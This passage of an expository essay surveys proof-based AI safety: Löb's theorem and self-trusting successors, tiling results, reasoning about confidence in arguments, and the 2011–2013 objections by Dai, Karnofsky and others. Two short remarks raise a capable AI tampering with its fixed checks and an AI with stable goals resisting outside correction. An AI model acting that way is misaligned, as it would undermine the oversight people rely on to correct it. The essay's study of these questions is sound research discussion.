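Yudkowsky's comment also argues for the necessity claim from how researchers think. He wrote that people who settle for a plan with a supposed 40% chance of success never examine it closely enough to find out that its real chance is about zero, and that only those who try to know that something works, at least for some part of the problem, develop the skill to see the flaws. He based this on the many proposals he had seen, and it may well be true of them. But the same problem could arise with proof, since a researcher with a finished theorem may stop asking whether the specification is any good. He also wrote that he had to use exact methods because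 he hadn't "yet thought of any way not to", which is a much weaker claim than "definitely".

### Can a program trust its successor's proofs?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an AI can prove its rewrites safe. Ordinary verification might be enough for a rewrite that only makes a calculation faster, but the Löbian obstacle arises when the rewrite produces a successor that will make its own decisions by proof.

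Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves □*P* → *P* ("if *T* proves *P*, then *P*"), then *T* proves *P*.

The derivation is short. It uses a sentence that refers to its own provability, along with three basic facts about proof that *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. First, if *T* proves a statement, *T* also proves that it proves that statement. Second, *T* can prove this first fact about itself. Third, *T* can prove that whenever it proves both *A* and "if *A*, then *B*", it proves *B*.

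1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
2. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", and it also proves that it proves *L*. From these it proves *P*. The Löb conditions allow this reasoning to take place inside *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof in *T* of □*L* → *P*.
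4. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
5. Since *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L*.
6. From steps 3 and 5, *T* proves *P*.

In the greenhouse, the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 looks like this:

1. The old program opens a vent only if it has a proof in *T* that opening the vent is safe for the plants.
2. The new version follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. The old program can read the new code, so it can prove "if the new version opens the vent, then *T* proves that opening it is safe".
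3. Before it hands over control, the old program needs to prove "if the new version opens the vent, then opening it is safe".
4. To get from step 2 to step 3, it needs "if *T* proves that opening the vent is safe, then opening it is safe", which has the form □*P* → *P*.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the vent is safe.

The old program would have to do this in advance for every action the new version might take. That defeats the purpose of building a better successor, which should find good actions that its predecessor could not.

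The old program can approve a successor that uses *T* if it uses a stronger system itself, consisting of *T* and the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. But that successor can only approve one that uses a weaker system than *T*, and each later system must be weaker still. An AI that expected to rewrite itself a billion times would have to start a billion levels up and would lose a level with every rewrite. The technical workarounds in the 2013 paper keep the AI from running out of levels.

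Requiring proof also means rejecting some good updates, however clever the logic. Moser and colleagues consider an automatic gate that decides whether a program may adopt an update and always gives an answer. They prove that no such gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any given gate, there is an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, provided its proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many good ones. An AI with such a gate might therefore be safe but improve more slowly than a less careful rival.

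### Partial ways around Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem still applies when programs search only for proofs up to some length, as real programs do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem, due to Andrew Critch, that covers searches with a sufficiently large limit. The theorem is helpful there. If a program is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, two copies of it will both find the proof and cooperate.

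James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) proves that safety proofs will exist for the successor's actions, which is step 2 in the greenhouse. The old program had to prove that the actions would be safe. Payor describes the outcome as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself with future decisions. Someone still has to infer from the existence of a proof that an action is safe. In practice that would be the people who chose *T* and have their own reasons for believing its proofs, so their confidence in *T* becomes part of *q*.

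Another approach is to prevent a program from changing part of itself. The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), suggested letting a successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Recent systems do something similar for practical reasons. The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrites its own code for proving theorems, but a fixed program checks its results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker doesn't rely on the agent's reports of success, and it rejects answers that substitute a different theorem. Wu and colleagues likewise protect their tests and their record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. People establish once, from outside, that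 these checks are reliable, so the programs don't have to. But the checks can't improve along with the program, and an AI as capable as the one the institute expected might find a way to interfere with them.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and it offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

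Most work since 2013 aimed at realistic agents has moved from certainty to probability. Bill Hibbard observed in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI had recently succeeded by shifting from logic to statistical learning, which made purely logical agents look like an unpromising model. Löb's theorem may matter less for agents that can revise their beliefs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses estimators that revise their answers as new arguments come in. Such an estimator could plausibly change its estimate on evidence that a good argument exists, even without having the argument.

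The most developed results of this kind come from Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, and two co-authors. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains that a set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties will avoid changing them when they modify themselves or their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose the action with the highest expected value, as judged from before they learned which situation they would be in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

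Suppose the agent could rewire itself today so that it will press the green button tomorrow. The proof assumes that this is worth exactly as much as pressing the green button tomorrow without rewiring. It also assumes that the agent expects tomorrow's choice to be at least as good as the best choice it can identify today. Rewiring therefore can't be better than leaving the choice until tomorrow.

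Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a lot. They compare the agent's faith in its later choice to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume that each modification can fix only one later choice and cannot lead to further modifications. They call their results mathematical sketches, and expect even the improved versions they have in mind to be "woefully unrealistic".

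The formal model assumes that every self-modification works exactly as intended, which excludes botched changes like the greenhouse program's. The institute worried mainly about such changes, but the theorem is only about whether an agent would want to change itself.

Demski (2025) continued the work in notes from October, which describe trying to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an agent communicate, starting from a proof sketch that turned out to be wrong. An undated follow-up by others, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimates to be off by some amount. It shows that the agent then prefers a modification by at most that amount, and that with enough learning the average error over time tends to zero.

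But a vanishing average may not be enough for repeated self-modification. If the error in round *t* is 1/*t*, the average over a million rounds is about 0.000014, but the errors add up to about 14, and the sum grows without limit. The errors in the follow-up are losses of expected value, not chances of corruption. If each were instead an independent chance of corruption, the AI would still be certain to lose its goals eventually.

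## What is the difference between confidence inside and outside an argument?

Even if an AI proved all its rewrites safe, its designers would still have to estimate *q*, the chance that the axioms or the specification contain an error. They can't get that number from the proof, which assumes its axioms. They have to judge the proof from outside, as they would any other argument, and the possibility of an error limits how confident the proof should make them.

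The blogger Scott Alexander described the limit in the LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight builds an election model from polls and demographics, and it gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander would be much less sure than that, even if he knew nothing else about the election. More than once in a billion attempts, a political scientist writes a model that bears no relation to reality, a programmer introduces a bug that ruins the results, or somebody at the website swaps the candidates' numbers.

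The model's figure is its internal confidence, the probability an argument gives to its conclusion if the argument is sound. External confidence is the probability one should give the conclusion after allowing for flaws in the argument. Alexander doesn't estimate the external confidence for the election, but suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and that the race would look 50-50 without it. The incumbent then has about a 0.5% chance of losing, which is five million times the model's figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility that the model is worthless.

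Alexander argues that any weakness in the model should move his estimate towards 50%, because that is what he would believe without it. This is his answer to the objection that a faulty model is as likely to be too cautious as too confident. If a man hallucinated an angel who announced the same odds, nobody would accept them just because they might equally well be too low. The result depends heavily on what people would believe without the model. Alexander mentions that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, and starting from 90% instead of 50%, the chance of losing is only 0.1%.

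### When the internal confidence is 100%

Alexander treats mathematical proof as a special case of this distinction. A proof gives its theorem an internal confidence of 100%, since a theorem with a sound proof cannot be false. Any remaining doubt comes only from the chance that somebody made a mistake, and he notes that mathematicians have overturned many proofs. Two months earlier, *Probability a number is prime* (2010) had raised the same issue about programs that test whether a large number is prime. A test's calculated chance of error may be below 1 in 10⁵⁰, but a bug in the program is far more likely.

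A mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, however. In the comments on *The dangers of zero and one* (2013), a reader posted a short program for recognising primes and said they would trust it with very high stakes after an hour spent proving it correct. The program reported that 1159 is not prime. Another reader noticed that it would wrongly report that 2 is not prime, though a third thought the hour of checking would have caught this. The answer about 1159 was still right, because 1159 is 19 × 61. If a proof has a 1% chance of containing an error, and half of all theorems with faulty proofs are false, the theorem has a 0.5% chance of being false.

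Yudkowsky had accepted the principle almost three years before Alexander's post. In *Infinite Certainty*, he argued that no one can be 100% confident even that 2 + 2 = 4, because they might have hallucinated or misremembered the evidence. He took 99.99% confidence to mean that a person could make 10,000 independent statements, all equally sure, and be wrong about once. He thought people might be that accurate with statements as certain as 2 + 2 = 4, but not with statements like "53 is a prime number".

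Peter de Blanc told a story about this in a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*. A friend told him that 7 was prime with probability 1 and agreed to pay him $100 if it ever turned out not to be. The friend accepted the same bet on 11, 13 and several other numbers, and lost on 51, which is 3 × 17.

Besides staying reliable however long they get, proofs make it clear where to look for a mistake, which should help people estimate how likely one is. In *Proofs, Implications, and Models* (2012), Yudkowsky wrote that the great virtue of a logical argument is that it exposes its premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or find an invalid step.

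### The formula

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already put the idea into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe occurs, *A* that the report's argument is sound, and ¬*A* that it is not. The vertical bar means "given". Then

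P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

P(*X*) is the chance of catastrophe, which is what people want to know. The report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. P(*A*) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(¬*A*) = 1 − P(*A*) is the chance that it isn't. P(*X*|¬*A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. Suppose also that a catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again with a chance of one in a thousand. Then

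P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report's argument was unsound.

The correction matters only when the report's figure is very small. As Ord and colleagues point out, an error term that doubles a risk of 0.001% would only raise a risk of 10% to 10.001%. The stakes also have to be high, because an extra one in a million chance of a house fire isn't worth spending time on.

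They also account for the chance that their own argument is flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report at face value. The probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

Both one-in-a-thousand figures in the example are invented. To estimate P(*A*) for a real argument, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newton's account of gravity. The model consists of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and decisions about what to leave out, such as the other planets. The calculation uses the model to work out whether the asteroid will hit.

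A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly right. It has to be adequate, which means accurate enough for the purpose. If *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is adequate and *C* that the calculation is correct, then

P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*).

P(*C*) is unconditional because people are no more likely to make arithmetic errors when the model is bad. Even a perfect calculation may add little to P(*A*). If P(*C*) is 99% and the other two factors are 90% and 95%, P(*A*) is about 85%. Removing every calculation error raises it only to 85.5%.

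The best data are about calculations. Studies of hospital drug charts found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Since 15–40% of those errors involved the dose, staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more careful than busy hospital staff, though not by many orders of magnitude, and estimate that they make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Many of those errors probably didn't affect the conclusions.

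"Probing the Improbable" gives examples of flawed models and theories but does not estimate how often such flaws occur. The bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

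The retraction rate of scientific papers gives a rough estimate of how often whole arguments are flawed. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But only 62% of retractions in one sample were for unintentional errors, and a typical medical paper is a poor guide to a safety report that many experts have checked. The figures show that one chance in a billion of a flaw is far too low, but they are too rough to determine whether the right number for a given report is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

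One can also look for flaws in a particular argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used language models to estimate the probability of specific flaws in an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The estimated probabilities were high for all but one, though further work on the argument would probably fix most of the flaws.

### Two arguments are better than one

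Any argument could be flawed, but a second argument for the same conclusion helps. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

A reader of *The dangers of zero and one* applied this to checking whether a number such as 1159 is prime. The reader would write a program and test it on small numbers, look the number up in a published table, and apply a different test by hand. These checks would fail at most 1 time in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 respectively, so all three would fail together at most one time in a million. The reader allowed for one exception, a delusion about prime numbers, which would spoil all of the checks.

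Shared errors limit how much confidence additional arguments can add. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins both, the chance that both fail is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be without the possibility of a shared mistake. A third or fourth argument that relied on the same assumption would hardly reduce that chance.

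Ord and colleagues considered the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider a good example of combined arguments, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. Some people feared that this particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and then cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature, would already have shown the danger. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

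### When doubt raises the risk

Subtracting P(*X*|*A*) from both sides of the formula gives

P(*X*) − P(*X*|*A*) = P(¬*A*) × [P(*X*|¬*A*) − P(*X*|*A*)].

Doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is unsound. When the argument's estimate is one in a billion, this is nearly always true, because almost any other estimate would be higher.

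Alexander's exception is a lottery with a billion players, in which Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. P(*X*|¬*A*) is therefore also one in a billion, and doubting the argument doesn't change the estimate. This holds only for some mistakes. One commenter pointed out that a person might have misheard "million" as "billion". If there is a 1% chance of that, Bob's chance of winning is about eleven in a billion.

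The colliders are harder to judge. An analysis for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which they say would far exceed the official risk. But 0.3% is the chance of a flaw in the argument, not the chance of a disaster. Flaws would add more risk than the official figure only if P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, were above about one in 1.5 million.

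That collider's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Moon and the visible stars through countless natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' view that experts miss serious flaws, although correcting this one didn't change the conclusion that the collider was safe.

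Ord and colleagues asked how small P(*X*|¬*A*), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider's risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. The total risk must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(*X*|¬*A*) must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

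Their critics mostly attacked this step. A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper, objected that a flaw would mean only that nobody had proved the collider safe. A commenter on Alexander's post went further, arguing that the collider could make black holes only if certain speculative theories were true, so if physicists were badly wrong about those theories, the danger would probably be smaller. Alexander reported that everyone in an earlier LessWrong discussion had put the chance of disaster below one in a million. If that figure also holds for P(*X*|¬*A*), flaws in the safety argument add one chance in ten billion, or less than one expected death. But people's confidence in "one in a million" rests partly on trusting physicists, and a serious flaw would be a reason to trust them less.

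Some readers worried that the reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the risks cancel out. That reply applies only when people have no more reason to fear acting than not acting.

### The hundredfold rule

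Some LessWrong commenters had argued from cosmic rays that the probability of a collider disaster was extremely small, in one case 1 in 10²⁵. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Alexander accepted that such numbers might be right inside the argument. But he wrote that if a person is only 99% sure the argument is sound, it can reduce their probability of disaster by at most a factor of a hundred.

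In the formula, if the argument makes disaster practically impossible when it is sound, P(*X*) is about 1% of P(*X*|¬*A*). This is a hundredfold reduction only if P(*X*|¬*A*) equals the probability the person started with. Alexander's rule therefore assumes that an unsound argument leaves people where they were before they heard it. For someone who started at one in a million, other assumptions give different results:

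| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| one in 100,000 | one in 10 million | tenfold |
| one in a million | one in 100 million | hundredfold |
| one in 10 million | one in a billion | thousandfold |

The assumption fits the hallucinated angel, whose announcement is worthless, better than it fits the cosmic-ray argument. Alexander noted that the cosmic-ray argument might be flawed because black holes from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth while those from the collider might not. Giddings and Mangano then reached the argument's original conclusion by a more complicated route involving white dwarf stars. Someone who expected most flaws in the argument to be repairable in this way would have been justified in going beyond a hundredfold reduction.

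A flaw in an argument can also be evidence against its conclusion. If a proof that the greenhouse program keeps every bed warm turns out to be wrong, the reason may be that the program lets the north side freeze. In that case, the proof's failure should leave people more worried than they were before they saw the proof. The hundredfold rule is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about how the argument might fail, but it isn't a mathematical limit.

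### The case for very high confidence

In January 2010, eleven months before Alexander's post, the LessWrong user komponisto argued in *Advancing Certainty* that people on the site were too afraid of overconfidence. He thought that imagining making a million statements was misleading because it makes people think of how tired they would get. He suggested they instead imagine programming their model of the world into a computer, which would produce a million answers in seconds. He argued that any doubt about the model needs its own reasons, and that "science has been wrong before" is a weak one. Scientists can find out why Kelvin went wrong and avoid his mistake, so in komponisto's view Kelvin's failure is weaker evidence about their predictions than about his own.

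He was responding partly to a puzzle Yudkowsky posed in September 2008. Yudkowsky would have been much more alarmed by a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider. Yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as well founded as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He admitted that this was inconsistent and left it unresolved. Komponisto resolved it by trusting the physics. He thought taking a far-fetched disaster seriously without evidence was a worse mistake than being overconfident.

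One commenter replied that there are good reasons for doubt. In experiments, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 40% of the time. The reply was that such results should change physicists' estimates somewhat, but surely not raise the minute chance that a marble statue will wave its arm to 1%.

Komponisto and Alexander resumed their disagreement in the comments under Alexander's post. Alexander argued that a modern physicist who has learned from Kelvin's mistakes belongs in the same group as all the earlier scientists who had learned from their predecessors' mistakes, possibly including Kelvin himself. He suggested checking whether the best physicists of 1950 predicted the next fifty years better than the best physicists of 1850 predicted theirs.

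Komponisto's example was the trial of Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder. After studying the case in detail, he had put her probability of guilt at about 0.001, and he regretted letting others talk him out of that estimate. He said that figures like 0.1 or 0.3 were for people who had read about the case for a few minutes. Alexander doubted that komponisto could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015, but we can't tell from one verdict whether 0.001 or 0.1 was the better-judged estimate. Alexander proposed that they compare their records on a large number of factual questions. He had just taken such a test and had been wrong on two of the ten answers he was 96% sure of.

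Chris Hallquist made a more precise objection to Yudkowsky's test in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* (2013). If 53 were not prime, it would have a prime factor smaller than 8, and it is easy to check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. Hallquist thought this justified at least 99.99% confidence. A person who tried to produce 9,999 more statements of the same quality would eventually get careless, but that would affect only the later statements. De Blanc's friend, who had been awake for a day, presumably didn't check 51 as carefully as Hallquist checked 53.

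Hallquist also showed that too much modesty can be harmful. Someone who thinks every trip out of the house carries a 0.1% risk of death may never go out, because taking that risk daily would kill a person in under three years on average.

Komponisto was right that doubt needs reasons, and a record of how often similar arguments fail is one. That record counts for less when someone can check every step, as Hallquist did with four divisions. It counts for more with the 30-step collider argument, which combined several fields of physics and contained a flaw that experts missed for years. The individual steps of a proof about an AI's goals could be as easy to check as Hallquist's divisions, but its assumptions about the world could contain flaws that experts miss, as the collider argument did.

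## Who objected that the proof itself might be wrong?

The experts who missed the flaw in the collider argument were working in a mature science. In late 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often commented on LessWrong, warned Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's new director, that the institute would have a harder job than those experts and less time to learn it. The comment reached a larger audience the following May, when Karnofsky quoted it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

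Dai worried that researchers would prove a design safe, then discover that the proof was wrong or relied on a wrong formal definition of safety. He said this often happens in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to write security proofs and what they should show. He expected proofs that an AI is Friendly to be even more error-prone, probably by a large margin, and thought nobody would have decades to refine the methods. Dai had himself found an attack on SSH2, a protocol for logging in securely to remote computers. Another reader noticed that the review article Dai recommended cites this attack.

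The argument-flaw objection holds that a safety proof cannot justify great confidence because the proof or its assumptions may be wrong. Alexander's post had made the same point about arguments in general a year before Dai. Dai added the track record of the kind of proof he considered most similar.

### Is cryptography the right comparison?

A reader questioned the choice of cryptography, since proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often than proofs that nobody can break a cryptographic system. Dai guessed at two reasons for the difference.

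People can test algorithms. If a sorting program contains a mistake, running it on a few lists will usually reveal it, so people seldom try to prove that a faulty program is correct. Running an encryption system doesn't reveal whether a clever attacker could break it, so cryptographers more often try to prove claims that are false. As a result, a larger share of the accepted results in cryptography would be false even if people in both fields were equally careful. Suppose, to use invented figures, that reviewers accept 80% of the proofs of true claims and 5% of the proofs of false ones. If 1% of the claims are false, about 0.06% of the accepted results are false. If half the claims are false, almost 6% of the accepted results are.

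Dai's other reason was that correctness is easier to define than security. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in sorted order. A cryptographer defining security has to decide what an attacker can see and do and what counts as a successful attack, and it's easy to leave something out. Dai thought Friendliness was worse than security in both respects.

Dai was talking about proving a whole design Friendly, though, while the institute mainly wanted to prove that an AI's goals persist. The problem of definition is smaller for that proof, because "the new version has the same goal" is easier to define than "the goal is good", but it remains, because an unchanged goal file can still come to mean something different. The problem of testing is about as bad as Dai feared. A program whose goal has changed may behave normally, and its makers could easily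 try to prove that a rewrite preserves the goal when it doesn't.

### A hundred reviewers

Karnofsky stated the objection much more forcefully in a May 2012 post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. His first objection was that an AI would be extraordinarily dangerous if it maximised a "Friendly" utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that the AI can aim for the best one.

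Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people. In his scenario, the institute also had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly, believed the argument was airtight, and had had it checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. He meant an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AI would cause, which in the institute's view would essentially wipe out humanity.

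He admitted he had no "tight argument" for this. He thought designing such a utility function was probably beyond even the best team, and he quoted Dai to illustrate his reasons, but he thought Dai had understated the risks.

Karnofsky worried that the definition of safety could be wrong in two ways. The formula might fail to express what the programmers want, as when "every bed" becomes "the average". Or it might express their values exactly, and those values might be disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen. The greenhouse owners might want every bed between 18 and 24 degrees, get it, and find that half their plants need a cold winter to flower. Karnofsky also imagined an AI with a good utility function and a flawed model of the world. The flaw might lie in its starting assumptions or in how it learned from observation, and might not show until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.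 The greenhouse program might predict temperatures accurately until it moved the heaters.

A proof of goal stability would not help with disastrous values or a flawed model of the world, and the institute had not claimed it would. Karnofsky's 90% was an estimate of how the whole project would turn out, not of how often proofs are wrong.

His underlying reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, which let people see the result of one step before they take the next. He described the institute's plan as "the world's largest bet" on a complex theory that nobody had tested experimentally. By the institute's own arguments, even a small error could be catastrophic.

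Without feedback from experiments, even 100 reviewers might not be enough. If each had an independent 5% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be only about 0.6%. But if the flaw lies in an assumption that everyone in the field shares, the hundredth reviewer is no more likely to notice it than the first. An experiment can expose a mistake that nobody suspects, but the decisive experiment here would be switching on a very powerful AI, and people might not get a chance to learn from the result.

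Some readers thought Karnofsky had misunderstood the plan. In a separate thread on this objection, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* (2012), one asked who had ever proposed not testing, which would be "a very silly thing to do". Another expected several generations of AI to find proofs and reason formally much better than people before any AI could improve itself. The reader thought this would reduce the risk without removing it. Such machines would probably make invalid proofs rarer, but they would not settle which values to put in the formula.

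### The institute's replies

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky at length, but only about a different objection, that the institute had ignored "tool AI". By a tool, Karnofsky meant something like Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the user decide whether to drive it, whereas an agent would carry out the plan itself. Yudkowsky argued that a tool able to plan better than humanity would pose many of the same problems, and that its makers would need the same kind of specialists. He did not discuss the 100 reviewers or the 90% figure.

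In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) mostly agreed with the first objection. He wrote that the institute had spent much of its effort showing people that their first 20 solutions to the problem all fail. His list of open problems already included the flawed model of the world.

Muehlhauser then gave reasons why the problem might be harder still. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revises its ontology, its basic picture of what kinds of things exist. Even the most careful researchers alive might not be clever enough to solve the problem, as Karnofsky also suspected. Perhaps no one would be unselfish enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that would make them ruler of the universe. Finally, the whole idea might be incoherent. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but Muehlhauser knew of no similar evidence that an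 agent could stably pursue a fixed set of preferences about the world. This doubt goes deeper than Dai's fear of a mistake in the proof that a design was safe, because there might be no such design to find.

Muehlhauser still thought the institute should try, because without the greatest possible effort "you almost certainly get uFAI", an Unfriendly AI. On that view, a 90% chance of failure is a reason to stop only if there is something better to do. He therefore argued that Karnofsky's case against Friendly AI depended on his case for tool AI. If tools were no safer than agents, Karnofsky's only remaining claim was that Friendliness theory could at best reduce the risk, which the institute had been "saying all along".

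But Karnofsky had written that the theory could achieve "at best only a limited reduction" in the chance of a bad outcome, and Muehlhauser dropped the words "only" and "limited" when he paraphrased this. A fall from 99% to 10% and a fall from 99% to 91% are both reductions, and Karnofsky expected something closer to the smaller one. Karnofsky also had some excuse for not knowing what the institute had been saying all along, since Muehlhauser had read a draft of his post and commented that its complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not clearly answered in the institute's writing.

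In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky denied that his objection to the institute's approach depended on tool AI being safer. Even if it wasn't, there might be safer approaches that the institute had not thought of, including some that would become possible only with better tools and further progress in AI. He thought the view that AI might be dangerous was fairly common, but he objected that the institute was promoting a particular approach to safety that seemed highly dangerous to him.

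Muehlhauser stood by his claim and thought they were talking past each other. He wrote that a self-improving agent was only one of the approaches under consideration, and that choosing among them required the expertise the institute hoped to bring together.

Karnofsky was right that someone without a better plan can still reasonably reject one that will probably fail. The chance that a better one will turn up later may be enough. But whether waiting is wise also depends on what others do in the meantime, and Muehlhauser was pessimistic about that. He argued in the same discussion that a worldwide ban on AI research would be unenforceable, because the work needs only a few computers and the commercial and military incentives are huge. If he was right, the institute could delay its own AI but not anyone else's.

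Readers of the separate thread also suggested that a failed attempt at Friendly AI could be worse than no attempt. An AI with nearly the right goals might create a world worse than a lifeless one, whereas an AI indifferent to people would have no particular reason to. One reader remarked that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a Friendly one and get the sign of something wrong. Another argued that an AI people had tried to make Friendly would be more likely to have stable goals, so it might resist outside influences that could have improved a messier one. So if the goals are wrong, a valid proof that they will persist is bad news. Someone replied that this could happen but asked for reasons to think it likely.

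### What if the proof fails?

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala warned in a LessWrong post that a future friendliness proof "may simply be wrong". They used one of Yudkowsky's own ideas to make this objection. But Fox also called for proof in his paper with Yampolskiy.

Fox and Sotala's argument was about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that mathematics already settles. The trillionth decimal digit of pi is either odd or even, but someone who hasn't looked it up should give each possibility about 50%. Yudkowsky studied this kind of uncertainty mostly so that an AI could reason about itself. They pointed out that it also applies to the institute's proofs, so the belief that a proof is correct should get a probability like any other belief.

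Yudkowsky could hardly deny that a proof might be wrong, since he had written in 2008 that nobody can be completely certain even that 2 + 2 = 4. The disagreement was over what to do about it. Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to also work on imperfect safety measures for AIs that other people would build without proofs. Fox said he would prefer a 40% chance of partial safety to a 10% chance of complete safety.

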